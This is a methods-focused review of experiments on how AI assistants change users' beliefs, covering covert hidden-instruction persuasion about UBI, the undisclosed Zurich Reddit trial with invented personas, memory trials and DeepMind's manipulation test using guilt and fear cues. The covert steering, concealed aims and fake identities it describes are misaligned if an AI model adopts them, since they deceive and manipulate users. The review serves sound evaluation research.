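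*Monotonicity* is the assumption that nobody would hear the argument from the unmodified assistant but miss it with the covert one. Fewer than 1% of people with the unmodified assistant heard the argument, so very few people could violate it.

Incomplete exposure cannot explain the whole gap between covert and overt persuasion. If hearing the covert argument had worked as well as the overt conversation, the assignment effect would have been 0.51 × 0.36, or 0.18 SD. The measured effect was less than a fifth of that. Incomplete exposure accounts for a factor of about two in the roughly tenfold gap, which leaves a factor of about five. The assistant argued its side in an average of about 2.7 conversations with each exposed participant, so these participants had several chances to be persuaded.

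The covert argument was much shorter than the overt one. The sentences that named UBI totaled 54 words in a typical covert conversation and 212 in a typical overt one. The covert argument also came in the middle of a conversation about something else.

But part of the remaining gap probably comes from timing. Participants in the overt group answered minutes after an assistant had argued with them, while the covert group might have heard the argument weeks earlier. In the British political trials, 36% to 42% of the effect remained after a month. If the overt effect faded at that rate, it would fall to about 0.14 SD, only twice the complier average effect. The overt group may also have changed their answers to please the researchers. Velez and his co-authors had planned another survey four weeks later that would have shown how much of each effect lasted, but they cancelled it because the covert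 effect was so small.

### Replaying earlier conversations

If exposure limits covert persuasion, people whose conversations give the assistant more openings to raise UBI should change their beliefs more. Velez and his co-authors measured these openings using each participant's conversations from the four weeks before treatment, because the assistant's behaviour could influence a count taken during the trial. They replayed the earlier conversations with the covert instruction switched on, recorded the share in which the assistant raised UBI, and used that share to predict later exposure.

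The predictions separated more exposed participants from less exposed ones. In the covert group, the third with the highest predicted exposure averaged 1.87 persuasive conversations per person, compared with 0.78 in the lowest third. Because the prediction depends only on what people did before the lottery, the covert and control participants within each third are comparable, and the difference between them is a valid estimate of the effect in that third.

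The effect was no larger among people with more predicted exposure. Each additional SD of predicted exposure changed it by −0.003 SD (interval −0.045 to 0.038), which rules out a large benefit from extra exposure but not a modest one. The covert group averaged 1.21 persuasive conversations. If each added the same amount, that amount would be about 0.028 SD, and the top third would have moved only about 0.03 SD more than the bottom third, a difference the trial was too small to detect. People with many openings may also be harder to persuade, for instance because they have thought more about economics, which would hide a real benefit of repetition.

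### Why recent exposure is harder to interpret

A later, unplanned analysis was more favourable to covert persuasion. Among the 24% of respondents who had a conversation with an opening for UBI in the 24 hours before the final survey, the assignment effect was 0.099 SD, nearly three times the effect in the full sample, and the complier average effect was 0.14. Among those with an opening in the previous seven days, the two effects were 0.059 and 0.087. One would expect this pattern if the covert argument had a moderate effect that faded within days.

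But people entered these groups through their own behaviour after the treatment began, and the treatment may have affected that behaviour. Suppose the covert assistant has no effect on anyone's opinion. The control and covert groups each start with 100 people, of whom half are sympathetic to UBI and rate it 60, and half are sceptical and rate it 40. In the control group everyone asks about money on the last day, and the average rating is 50. In the covert group, the remarks about UBI irritate 25 of the sceptics, who stop asking about money. The 75 people who still ask have an average rating of 53.3, so the assistant appears to have raised support by 3.3 points.

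Such a bias is less likely because participants averaged about 18 conversations with an opening during the treatment, whether or not they had the covert assistant. But the people who had those conversations could still differ between the two groups. Even without any bias, someone who had an opening within the last day is probably a frequent user, so the larger effect could be due to the kind of person rather than to how recently they heard the argument. Velez and his co-authors therefore say that these estimates should not be treated as causal. To test whether the effect fades, researchers could randomly choose the week in which each person's assistant starts to argue.

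### A side experiment on social media

An earlier experiment on the same platform suggests that hidden instructions can change users' views when they talk enough about the subject, even though the assistant had only a weak effect on views about UBI. During the third week of the habituation period, the researchers randomly instructed the assistant either to argue that social media is good for mental health or to present both sides. In both cases, they told it never to reveal its aim. They then paid participants to discuss social media with it.

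The one-sided assistant moved views by 0.168 SD more than the balanced one (0.095 to 0.240). Three weeks later the difference was 0.101 SD, and it stayed between 0.06 and 0.08 SD until the eighth week. In the final survey, about nine weeks after the instructions had ended, it was 0.03 SD and no longer distinguishable from zero. Much of the initial change was in a factual belief about whether scientists consider social media harmful. People who had used the one-sided assistant were less likely to agree that scientists do. That difference was 0.19 SD at first and about 0.1 SD from the third week to the eighth.

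An assistant with a hidden aim can therefore still persuade people if they discuss the subject with it at length. The experiment cannot show exactly how much length matters, because the issue and the comparison group also differed from those in the UBI trial, and the researchers had not registered the experiment in advance. It was also their only test in which an assistant with a hidden aim had its users' full attention. A company could reproduce those conditions for any subject users bring up themselves, such as a medical treatment or a choice of pension.

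### What users noticed

The covert group rated the assistant 0.128 SD higher than the control group did on trying to persuade them, and 0.120 SD higher on seeming biased. They were also less willing to recommend it to a friend and to keep using it, by 0.113 SD in each case. Their trust in it and the number of messages they sent did not measurably change. People in the overt group noticed the persuasion far more, rating their conversation 1.55 SD higher on attempted persuasion than people who had chatted about autumn did.

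For a company, this suggests a trade-off between how strongly an assistant argues and how many users it annoys, but the evidence is only two data points, one very gentle and one very blunt. An assistant that argued in a full paragraph might be much more persuasive and only slightly more noticeable, or the reverse. The averages also don't show whether most users became a little suspicious or a few became certain.

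Users' suspicions are not a reliable way to detect covert persuasion, because a difference of 0.13 SD is visible only in a comparison of large groups. Velez and his co-authors propose that outsiders repeatedly send an assistant the same questions and check whether its answers change. A covert instruction has to affect the assistant's messages to work, but it would take a large sample to find one that does so in only 3.4% of conversations.

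### Would a determined company do better?

The trial covered one issue, UBI. Velez and his co-authors chose it partly because they expect smaller effects on more familiar and divisive issues, where opinions are firmer. That is a reasonable expectation for single issues, but a company could also tilt an assistant's answers slightly to the left or right on everything. Such a tilt would not depend on a particular issue coming up. The researchers reply that auditors would have many more chances to notice it. That is true, but the size of its effect is still unknown.

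Payment probably inflated exposure, since participants got $4 for each week in which they had at least ten conversations. The suggested questions also led some of them to economics. But participants had used the assistant for only a month, and people who have confided in one for years might be easier to influence. Participants had also read, when they gave their consent, that they might encounter persuasive information, which may have put them on guard.

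The restrained instruction is a more serious limitation. The trial tested what happens when an assistant mentions a policy in passing, but a company with a strong interest in the result could ask for more. The researchers also changed only the instructions. In the British trials, a reward model that selected persuasive replies added 2.3 points to the effect of open models, and a company could similarly train its assistant to find openings and use them well. The models themselves were persuasive when they argued openly. In a separate experiment with 1,000 people, an overt conversation about UBI moved opinion by 0.56 SD with DeepSeek and 0.82 SD with Claude. The trial is therefore good evidence about quietly changing an assistant's instructions, the easiest kind of manipulation to carry out, but much weaker evidence about an assistant trained to persuade.

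Even a very small effect could matter in a close vote. If half of all voters use the same assistant and it raises their support for a proposal by 1 percentage point, overall support rises by half a point. That is enough to pass a proposal that would otherwise have lost by 49.8% to 50.2%. The trial's estimate for the $1,500 payment was 1 point, but its interval includes both zero and effects of more than 3 points.

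Election results cannot settle whether AI persuaded many voters. Tadepalli points out that Republicans paid for about 90% of the AI-generated advertising in the 2026 midterms, yet polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races, and takes this as a sign that AI persuaded few voters. But nobody knows how Republicans would have done without the ads, and polls that are off by four points are too inaccurate to detect a one-point effect.

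### The undisclosed trial on Reddit

A covert trial avoids the problem of wary volunteers. Researchers at the University of Zurich ran one between November 2024 and March 2025 on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes the poster's view, the poster awards it a symbol called a delta. *Can AI Change Your View?* reports that the researchers used accounts posing as ordinary users to publish AI-written replies to 1,061 posts.

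The researchers randomly assigned each post to one of three kinds of reply. Generic replies received a delta 17% of the time. Replies tailored to the poster's age, politics and other traits, which a model had guessed from earlier posts, received one 18% of the time. Replies from a model trained on the forum's successful comments received one 9% of the time, and human comments 3% of the time.

These rates cover only 478 posts because the researchers discarded every post that was later deleted. That removed 55% of the sample after treatment, and the replies may have influenced which posts were deleted. Suppose generic and tailored replies each persuade 10 out of 100 authors. If the tailored replies unsettle 50 of the unpersuaded authors into deleting their posts, the measured success rate for tailored replies becomes 10 out of 50, or 20%, and they look twice as persuasive as the generic ones.

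If the generic condition lost 55% of its posts, as the trial did overall, the worst-case bounds on its success rate among all posts are 8%, if none of the deleted posts would have earned a delta, and 63%, if all of them would have. Keeping every post in the analysis and counting deleted ones as failures would have preserved the random assignment, but the outcome would then have been whether a post both survived and earned a delta.

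Even the lower bound is well above the human rate of 3%, but the researchers did not randomise that comparison. People choose which posts to answer and may comment hours into a long discussion. The AI picked the best of 16 drafts and usually replied within about 15 minutes, and the researchers had excluded posts that required recent knowledge. They report that adjusting for reply speed did not change the result, but that adjustment does not account for the other differences. The trial also had no control posts without an AI reply, so it cannot show how many posters would have changed their minds anyway.

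Nobody on the forum had agreed to take part, and the researchers planned to tell the community only after the trial ended. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports that the accounts' invented identities included a sexual assault survivor and a trauma counsellor. Anyone persuaded by the survivor's testimony was therefore responding to made-up evidence. Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) reports that the university stood by its approval of the study but indicated that the principal investigator had received a warning. The university's ethics committee had recommended non-binding changes, and the researchers later decided not to publish, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*.

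Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, calls the trial unethical but more realistic for that reason, since people who misuse AI will also lie and won't ask for consent. That is a fair point about the replies, but the setting was less typical, because everyone who posts on r/ChangeMyView has asked strangers to argue with them. The Zurich trial therefore didn't test the step at which the assistant in Velez et al.'s study most often failed, which was finding an occasion to argue.

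## Assistants that adapt to a user over weeks

The covert assistant in the eight-week trial followed the same hidden instruction throughout. Many commercial assistants also draw on earlier conversations, so they may respond to a user differently in the eighth week than in the first. MIT's *Personalization features can make LLMs more agreeable* describes research in which such features often made models more agreeable over long conversations, or more likely to mirror the user's point of view.

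An assistant that mirrors its users' views could push supporters and opponents of a congestion charge in opposite directions and leave the average opinion unchanged. Researchers therefore also need to measure whether users move further in the direction they already leaned than similar people in a control group do.

### Five days of relationship advice

*Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026) reports a five-day Google DeepMind trial of two kinds of personalisation. The trial randomly assigned 992 people to one of three assistants. Each day, they spent 15 to 20 minutes discussing a set topic with their assistant, such as personal boundaries or forgiveness. The control assistant started afresh every day. The memory assistant received a summary of all earlier sessions, which a model rewrote each night. The survey assistant received a description of the participant, based on a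 long questionnaire about personality, values, politics and recent life.

The trial measured some beliefs, but only about AI and about the participants themselves. The other outcomes concern trust, attachment and behaviour.

| Outcome | Kind | Memory against control | Survey against control |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is acceptable to seek advice from AI | Belief | −0.22* | −0.15* |
| It is acceptable to seek emotional support from AI | Belief | −0.18* | −0.03 |
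| I can rely on my own abilities | Belief | −0.05 | 0.00 |
| I would act on today's advice (first session, 1 to 7) | Trust | −0.34* | −0.39* |
| Closeness to the assistant (average, 1 to 7) | Attachment | +0.03 | +0.06 |
| Impossible suggestions accepted (out of 10) | Behaviour | +0.12 | +0.17 |
| Plausible suggestions accepted (out of 10) | Behaviour | +0.48* | +0.28 |

An asterisk marks p < 0.05. All the marked results come from exploratory analyses without a correction for multiple tests, so some may be due to chance. The suggestions in the last two rows were uses for a paperclip, such as resetting a router (plausible) or extending a wifi signal (impossible).

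Participants rated their closeness to the assistant by choosing one of seven pictures of the relationship. "Attachment" is a loose label for this rating, because *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a review of 12 studies that did not find true psychological attachment to chatbots. The average effect of memory on closeness has a 95% interval of about −0.23 to 0.28 points, which rules out a large effect but not a small one.

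Closeness rose by 0.15 points per session with all three assistants, and ratings of competence and usefulness also rose. Akbulut and colleagues attribute these increases to repeated exposure, which is plausible, but the trial had no group that answered the same questions without talking to an AI. The topics also changed, from the foundations of a healthy relationship on the first day to planning a difficult conversation on the fifth. Random assignment supports comparisons between the assistants but not between the first and last days.

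The results for advice show that the personalised assistants differed from the control in more than personalisation. After the first session, people with the memory assistant were less willing to act on its advice, although its memory was still empty. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that people may resist a model that seems to know them too soon, but this cannot explain the first-session result. They acknowledge that the assistant's instructions may be responsible, because both personalised assistants had instructions on how to tailor their replies. Under the published instructions, these two assistants, but not the control, also had to match the user's tone and avoid catastrophising. A stricter test would give the control assistant the same instructions and an empty memory every day. The memory and control assistants would then be identical in the first session, so any large difference between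 their users after it would indicate a problem.

Akbulut and colleagues also report that the control and memory groups became less comfortable asking other people for advice, but their figures do not establish this. Participants ended the study 0.62 points less comfortable asking a friend than asking the chatbot, which is a difference between two kinds of adviser rather than a change over time. The question about chatbots also changed, from asking about AI chatbots such as ChatGPT beforehand to asking about the one the participant had just used for five days.

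### How earlier sessions carry over

When an assistant has memory, the conversation history extends back before today's first message. Each night, the software in the trial combined the old summary with the day's transcript to make a new summary, which the assistant received the next day. The summary left out some details, but the assistant couldn't see those details on later days either, so a researcher who stores every summary and transcript still has everything the assistant used.

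A participant's session on Monday can affect their answers on Friday, both because they remember it and because the assistant's summary of it shapes what the assistant writes on Friday. Researchers call this lasting influence *carry-over*. They can delete the assistant's memory, but they cannot make the participant forget the session.

Carry-over is a problem for trials in which each person uses both assistants. Suppose a week with the memory assistant raises trust by 4 points and the increase lasts. People who use the memory assistant first are still 4 points up during their week with the control assistant, so their trust is the same in both weeks. People who use it second have 4 points more trust in that week than in their first. Averaging the two orders gives an effect of 2 points, half the true one. A break between the weeks helps only if the effect fades during it.

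Assigning each person to one assistant for the whole period, as Akbulut and colleagues did, avoids this error because the final difference between the groups includes all the carry-over. But it does not show which sessions produced the difference or what would have happened if the assistant had used its memory less often.

### Why adjusting for usage can mislead

People at home decide how often to open an assistant, and they may return more often to one that remembers them than to one that doesn't. Usage is then a result of the treatment, so comparing only people who used the two assistants equally often can hide a real effect, even though that comparison seems fairer.

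For example, an assistant might favour the congestion charge and raise support for it by half a point per conversation, with or without memory. In a month, people have an average of 10 conversations with it without memory and 20 with memory. Support rises by 5 points without memory and 10 with it, so memory adds 5 points. But there is no difference among people who had the same number of conversations. Adjusting for that number removes the effect because memory works entirely by increasing use.

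Adjusting for usage can also make an effect appear where there is none. In the next example, neither version changes anyone's opinion. Each group contains 50 enthusiasts, who rate the charge at 70, and 50 sceptics, who rate it at 40. Enthusiasts use both versions heavily. Sceptics use the assistant lightly if it has no memory, but half of them use it heavily if it does.

| Use | Average rating without memory | Average rating with memory |
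|---|---|---|
| Heavy | 70 (50 enthusiasts) | 60 (50 enthusiasts, 25 sceptics) |
| Light | 40 (50 sceptics) | 40 (25 sceptics) |
| Everyone | 55 | 55 |

Memory has no effect on support, as the bottom row, which ignores usage, correctly shows. The apparent 10-point drop among heavy users arises only because memory changed who the heavy users were.

Adjusting for usage from before the trial is safe, because the treatment cannot have affected it. Akbulut and colleagues repeated their analysis, adjusting for participants' self-reported frequency of AI chatbot use before the first session. The adjustment did not change which differences between assistants were significant at the 5% level.

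Researchers can measure the effect of using an assistant by randomising usage. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 active ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either one day or fourteen. The longer break reduced loneliness (estimated effect −0.10, p = 0.03), and the difference remained two weeks after people resumed using AI (−0.16, p = 0.02). The same design could measure effects on beliefs, but the estimate would include the effect of whatever people did instead of talking to an assistant. Participants in this study, for example, reported turning to other people for help.

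Another option is to require a minimum amount of use and randomise the topic of conversation. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) describes a 28-day trial in which participants had to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day and were randomly assigned to discuss personal topics, non-personal topics or anything they liked. Emotional support made up 43% of conversations in the personal group and 10% in the open-ended group, so the assignment greatly changed what people talked about.

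### When the assistant changes during the trial

Trials of response policies assume that each policy stays the same throughout the trial and does not depend on other participants' conversations. Fresh and Shin call this assumption *stable and independent policy implementation* and list conversational memory, updates and shared sources of information as threats to it. But memory of the user's own sessions need not violate the assumption. If the researcher defines the policy as a rule for the whole month, including how the assistant stores and uses what it learns, the rule stays the same even though its output changes.

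An update by the provider does change the rule. Suppose memory raises support by 2 points with the old model and 6 with the new one, and half the participants finish before the update while the other half start after it. The trial would find an average effect of 4 points, which describes neither model. The comparison would still be fair because both groups contain the same mix of models, but not if the provider updated only the version with memory, since the effect would then include the difference between the models. An update would also make changes over time harder to interpret, because it could produce the same pattern as growing familiarity.

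Updating an assistant can itself affect its users. Boles (2026) reports in *Chatbot attachment issues* that some users of AI companions grieve when an update alters the companion's personality. Their later ratings would reflect the loss of the old companion as well as the qualities of the new one, so they would poorly predict how new users will react. Researchers can avoid this problem by running a fixed version of the model themselves. If they can't, they should record which version each participant used and when, and report the effect for each version.

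Systems that learn during the trial are harder to study. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026) describes a coaching chatbot that chooses among 23 short exercises for stressed users. Users rate how well each exercise worked, and the software uses the ratings to update its choices. If the software keeps separate scores for each user, the scores are a form of memory and the policy is stable. If it pools the scores, each user's treatment depends on earlier users' ratings. If the treatment and control groups share scores, the control group helps train the assistant that the treatment group uses.

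To study a system that learns from all its users, a researcher can run several separate copies and randomly assign groups of people to them. She then has to treat each copy, rather than each person, as one observation. A trial with 20 copies and 50 people per copy may therefore be much less precise than one with 1,000 independent participants.

### Randomising by session

In a micro-randomised trial, the software can decide randomly at the start of each session or day whether to switch the assistant's memory on. This works like randomising single messages, but the unit is a whole session or day. Louie and Converse (2026), in *Micro-Randomized Trial of an AI-Simulated Practice Tool for Therapeutic Skills*, used this design with 25 students over a five-week psychotherapy course. After practising on simulated patients, students either did or did not get AI feedback, and reflected in writing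 on either single utterances or the whole session. AI feedback combined with reflection on single utterances did better than the other three combinations on engagement and educational value. Such small trials are possible because each person is randomised repeatedly and so contributes many comparisons.

The usual estimand is the *causal excursion effect*, which *Estimating Time-Varying Causal Excursion Effect in Mobile Health with Binary Outcomes* (2019) defines as an average over the treatments a person received earlier. It measures how an outcome soon after a session depends on whether the treatment was on. This short-run effect can be the same for two assistants with very different long-run effects.

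Two hypothetical assistants are each tested in a 20-session trial, where the software switches memory on with a probability of 50% in each session. With both assistants, a session with memory raises trust by 1 point. The increase is permanent with the first assistant but disappears before the next session with the second.

| Comparison | Permanent effect | Fading effect |
|---|---|---|
| Rating just after a session, memory on or off | 1 | 1 |
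| Final rating, memory on or off in the first session | 1 | 0 |
| Final rating, memory in 60% of sessions or 50% | 2 | 0.1 |
| Final rating, memory always or never | 20 | 1 |

The first row is the excursion effect, which does not distinguish the two assistants. The second row is the kind of effect Qian proposes for long-run outcomes. It compares final ratings under two policies that differ in one session and leave most of the other sessions to the trial's randomization. This comparison tests whether one session has a lasting effect, but single-session effects add up to the effect of permanent memory only if no session strengthens or weakens the effect of another.

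If having the assistant's memory on yesterday makes people more likely to return today, the treatment affects how many sessions there are to randomise. Comparing today's sessions is still fair, but covers only the people who came back. For a long-run outcome, the software should randomly assign a memory setting every day to every participant, including those who don't open the assistant, and the researcher should measure the final outcome for everyone.

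### Long-run effects of changed probabilities

The third row of the table concerns how the final rating would change if the treatment became more common. Wolf, Mitra and Ertefaie (2026) developed a method for such questions in *Nonparametric Estimation of Optimal Stochastic Just-In-Time Adaptive Interventions for Distal Outcomes*. Their motivating example is a ten-day trial with people trying to quit smoking, in which an app could randomise up to six times a day whether to send a prompt. The outcome of interest, such as whether the person still smokes, may come months later.

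The method evaluates a family of policies in which the probability of a prompt depends on the person's current state, such as her mood and whether she has cigarettes to hand. For each policy, it reweights the participants by how likely their sequence of prompts would have been under that policy, then averages their final outcomes. As with the odds shift, each person's weight is a product of factors, one for each decision point. This gives a curve of the expected final outcome under each policy, which researchers can also use to pick the best policy.

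The products of the weights become unstable in long trials. In the 20-session example, raising the probability of memory from 50% to 60% leaves 1,000 participants with about the precision of 456 unweighted ones, and raising it to 80% leaves them with the precision of about 2.

Wolf and colleagues therefore *tilt* the new policy towards the one the trial used, most strongly in the early sessions. At decision point t out of T, the tilted policy gives the new probability a weight of (t/T)^α and the old probability the remaining weight. With α = 1 and a target of 80%, the probability of memory is 65% in the tenth session and reaches 80% only in the last. The effective sample size of the 1,000 participants is then about 97 instead of 2.

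Tilting gains this precision by estimating the effect of a different policy. If the effect of memory is permanent, using it in 80% of sessions throughout, rather than 50%, adds 6 points to the final rating. The tilted policy adds only 3.15 points because it hardly changes the early sessions. The method chooses α from the data, so that tilting shrinks as the sample grows.

In simulations with 500 people and 50 decision points, tilting cut the typical error in the estimate of the best policy by about 63%. The confidence intervals contained the true best policy 98% of the time, up from 85%. But intervals for the expected outcome became less reliable for policies far from the one the trial used. Wolf and colleagues also considered only final outcomes, and every simulated person supplied one, whereas people in a real trial may stop answering. A researcher who mainly wants to know the effect of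 permanent memory should assign some people to it.

### Randomising in stages

A company that wants to change users' minds could also adapt its approach to their responses, for example by starting with hints and arguing openly only with users whose views have not changed. *Sequential multiple assignment randomised trials* (SMARTs) test such strategies by randomising people at a few planned stages, with later options that depend on how each person responded to earlier ones. Fresh and Shin, who apply the idea to single messages, note that these trials often aim to find or compare adaptive strategies.

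Suppose 100 people start with an assistant that drops hints in favour of the congestion charge. After two weeks, 40 have become more supportive. They continue with hints, and their support averages 60 at the end. The software randomly assigns 30 of the other 60 people to open arguments and 30 to more hints. Final support averages 50 in the open-argument group and 42 in the group that got more hints.

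Hinting first and then arguing openly with those who have not moved would produce an average of 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 50 = 54. The simple average of the 70 people whose treatment matched this strategy is 55.7, which is too high because they include all 40 people who responded to hints but only 30 of the 60 who did not. Counting each of those 30 twice corrects this. Hints alone would produce an average of 49.2, so arguing openly adds 4.8 points.

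The second lottery also shows that open argument adds 8 points among people whom hints had not moved. To compare the whole strategy with no persuasion, the researcher needs another group, randomly assigned at the start to an assistant that never promotes the charge.

All these effects include carry-over from the first stage, but they are long-run effects only if the researcher measures the outcome late enough. A rating taken minutes after the last open argument would mix the lasting effect of earlier sessions with the immediate effect of that conversation. If she asks for the rating again two months later, she can use the same two lotteries to estimate how much of each strategy's effect has lasted.

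## Google DeepMind's test for harmful manipulation

Most of the trials so far studied how persuasion works. A developer about to release a model has the narrower question of whether that model can change people's beliefs and actions enough to cause serious harm. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut and colleagues built a test to help answer this question and applied it to Google's Gemini 3 Pro. They ran nine studies with 10,101 participants, covering public policy, finance and health in the United Kingdom, the United States and India.

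### What a participant does

Suppose Grace, who lives in Leeds, joins the public policy study. The software randomly picks one of three British policies for her, for example spending on high-speed rail instead of local transport. She rates her support for it from 0 to 100. About a third of participants then go to each of three conditions, at random:

- The *cue-instructed assistant* has a covert goal, which is to move Grace towards one side of the question, and an instruction to use specific manipulative techniques, or cues, such as appeals to guilt. The paper calls this explicit steering.
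- The *goal-only assistant* also has a covert goal, but its instructions do not tell it to use the cues, and they forbid it to invent misinformation or deceive her. The paper calls this non-explicit steering.
- The control group talks to no one. Its members turn over six cards with short arguments, either all for the policy or all against it.

After at least five exchanges with an assistant, or all six cards, Grace rates the policy again. She can then sign a petition that matches her final view and, after that, donate some or all of her £3 bonus to a non-profit that campaigns for the same side. The researchers invented the non-profit, and they forbid participants to leave the browser window so that nobody can look it up. At the end, they explain the deception in a video and a text, and participants must take a quiz.

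The other two domains follow the same steps with different tasks, and with invented funds and supplements.

| Domain | Belief | Commitment | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Support for a policy | Sign a petition | Donate part of the bonus |
| Finance | How to split an imaginary £1,000 between a stable and a risky fund | Ask to see a financial adviser | Stake an extra £1 on the chosen split |
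| Health | Preference between a strong supplement with side effects and a gentler one | Ask to see a health adviser | Give up part of the bonus for a trial pack |

### Turning ratings into yes-or-no outcomes

Akbulut and colleagues divided participants by whether their first rating agreed with the side the assistant or cards would take, rather than comparing average ratings. People who began on the opposite side counted as a *flip* if they crossed the midpoint. People who began on the same side, or at exactly 50, counted as *strengthened* if they moved at least half of the remaining distance to the end of the scale, so someone who began at 60 had to reach 80.

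These outcomes miss many real changes. In the congestion-charge example, the persuading assistant raised average support by 5 points. But no opponent ended above 50 and no supporter moved halfway to 100, so the assistant would score zero on both outcomes. Yet a move of only 2 points, from 49 to 51, counts as a flip.

Dividing people by their first rating keeps the experimental groups comparable because people gave that rating before the treatment. But flips and strengthened beliefs are measured in different people and require different changes in rating, so a larger effect on flips does not show that opponents are easier to persuade. Neither effect is the average across everyone, which a developer would need to predict what happens after release.

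### The results

The study reports *odds ratios* comparing each assistant with the cards, with 95% intervals. In the policy domain, 371 people with the cue-instructed assistant strengthened their belief and 289 did not, odds of 1.28. With the cards, the odds were 312 to 354, or 0.88. The odds ratio is 1.28/0.88, or 1.46, where 1 would mean no difference. An odds ratio of 2 does not mean that twice as many people changed, so the table also gives percentages, calculated from the study's counts.

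| Outcome | Cards | Goal-only assistant | Cue-instructed assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Public policy** | | | |
| Strengthened | 47% | 55%; 1.39 (1.12 to 1.73) | 56%; 1.46 (1.17 to 1.81) |
| Flipped | 31% | 46%; 1.83 (1.43 to 2.35) | 49%; 2.10 (1.64 to 2.69) |
| Commitment | 34% | 39%; 1.25 (1.06 to 1.48) | 40%; 1.34 (1.13 to 1.58) |
| Money | 12% | 15%; 1.25 (0.98 to 1.58) | 15%; 1.25 (0.99 to 1.58) |
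| **Finance** | | | |
| Strengthened | 17% | 42%; 3.53 (2.71 to 4.61) | 49%; 4.76 (3.65 to 6.21) |
| Flipped | 35% | 62%; 3.05 (2.33 to 3.98) | 65%; 3.44 (2.63 to 4.51) |
| Commitment | 17% | 19%; 1.16 (0.93 to 1.45) | 20%; 1.20 (0.96 to 1.49) |
| Money | 52% | 60%; 1.38 (1.16 to 1.63) | 62%; 1.52 (1.28 to 1.81) |
| **Health** | | | |
| Strengthened | 58% | 50%; 0.73 (0.58 to 0.93) | 59%; 1.04 (0.82 to 1.32) |
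| Flipped | 46% | 41%; 0.79 (0.62 to 1.02) | 55%; 1.42 (1.11 to 1.82) |
| Commitment | 20% | 21%; 1.05 (0.85 to 1.29) | 21%; 1.07 (0.87 to 1.32) |
| Money | 10% | 10%; 1.02 (0.77 to 1.36) | 11%; 1.16 (0.87 to 1.53) |

Both assistants changed beliefs more than the cards did in policy and finance. In health, the only advantage over the cards was that the cue-instructed assistant flipped more beliefs, and the goal-only assistant strengthened fewer beliefs than the cards did. Effects on behaviour were smaller and less consistent. Neither assistant on its own significantly raised donations in the policy domain, but combining the two groups gives an increase of 2.6 percentage points (0.2 to 4.9), so a small effect is likely.

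The behavioural outcome for petitions counts people who signed for the side that the assistant or cards had taken, but the software only offered people a petition that matched their final view. An assistant that changes more minds therefore gives more people the chance to sign for its side, even if it makes nobody keener to sign. If everyone who began on the assistant's side stayed there, this alone would account for about 4 of the 7 points by which the cue-instructed assistant raised signing. In finance and health, the behavioural outcomes depend only on the participant's own final choice. Someone who rejected the assistant's advice and staked her £1 on the opposite strategy would count too, so the extra stakes may be partly due to people becoming more confident in an investment by talking about it.

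The finance groups were also uneven, with 1,020 people in the card group and 1,144 and 1,145 in the other two. If people were equally likely to be assigned to each group, an imbalance this large would occur less than 1% of the time, so an auditor should ask whether more people dropped out of the card group. Dropout would probably not overturn the result. Even if 124 people had left the card group and all of them would have staked money, including them would bring the group's share to 57%, still below the 62% for the cue-instructed assistant.

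### What the comparison with cards measures

The cards are also meant to persuade, so the odds ratios measure how much better the assistants did than a few one-sided paragraphs, rather than the assistants' whole effect on belief. Using an unrelated conversation as the control, like the ones about dogs and cats in the conspiracy trials, would have given a better estimate of the whole effect.

This matters most when comparing domains. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that the model's manipulation was highly effective in finance and least effective in health. But the cue-instructed assistant strengthened the beliefs of 59% of people in health and only 49% in finance. The odds ratio is much higher in finance because the finance cards strengthened the beliefs of only 17% of people, compared with 58% for the health cards. The finance cards gave analysts' views, whereas the health cards contained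 enthusiastic reviews, supposedly from a focus group. Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge that this could explain part of the difference between domains.

Even within one domain, the gap between an assistant and the cards has several possible causes. People who talked to an assistant could ask questions, probably read more text, and dealt with a model that had an instruction to win them over. The design cannot tell these apart, but a few extra groups could:

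| Extra group | What comparing it with an existing group would show |
|---|---|
| One long text with the same arguments as a typical conversation | Against the cards, the effect of more information; against the assistant, the effect of interaction |
| An assistant with no goal except to help the person decide | Against the goal-only assistant, the effect of steering |
| A conversation about something else | Against any group, that treatment's whole effect |

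The helpful assistant is the most important omission, because it is closest to what ordinary users get. Akbulut and colleagues included one only in simulated dialogues, where a second model played the participant, so there were no beliefs to measure.

A good argument for the cards, however, is that Google DeepMind wants to know how much harm a model could add compared with a world without generative AI, where people would read static text. Six cards are still a weak substitute for what a manipulator could do without AI, which includes hiring canvassers or buying advertisements.

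### What the two assistants isolate

Comparing the two assistants avoids these problems because both groups talked to the same model, so random assignment shows the effect of changing the instructions. In policy, the two groups didn't differ significantly on any of the four outcomes. In finance, the share of beliefs strengthened was 7 percentage points higher with the cue-instructed assistant (2 to 13). In health, the share strengthened was 9 points higher with that assistant (3 to 14), and the share flipped was 14 points higher (8 to 21).

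The two assistants' instructions differed in two ways, and either could explain these differences. Only one assistant was told to use guilt, fear and the other cues, and only the goal-only assistant was told not to invent misinformation or deceive. The ban on deception may matter most in health, because the supplements don't exist and an honest assistant can add little to a short description. Participants there rated the goal-only assistant's knowledge 2.8 out of 5 and the cue-instructed assistant's 3.3, while in policy both scored above 4.3. In the conspiracy experiments by Costello, Pelrine and their co-authors, false beliefs rose much less when the assistant was told to be accurate. Testing a third assistant with both the cue instruction and the ban on deception would show whether the cues have an effect of their own.

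### Whether countries differ in susceptibility

Akbulut and colleagues found differences between countries on every outcome in every domain. Participants in India differed significantly from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, while British and American participants differed from each other in 5 of 12. Participants in India were more likely to commit themselves or give up money in policy and health, although fewer of them strengthened their beliefs.

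These tests pool all three conditions, including the cards, so they do not show that the assistants had different effects in different countries. Suppose 50% of Indians sign a petition after talking to an assistant and 40% after reading cards, while in Britain the figures are 30% and 20%. The assistant adds 10 points in both countries, but the pooled test would still show a large difference between the countries. The policies also differed. Indians discussed farm subsidies, a national minimum wage and gig workers, while the British discussed private schools, railways and facial recognition.

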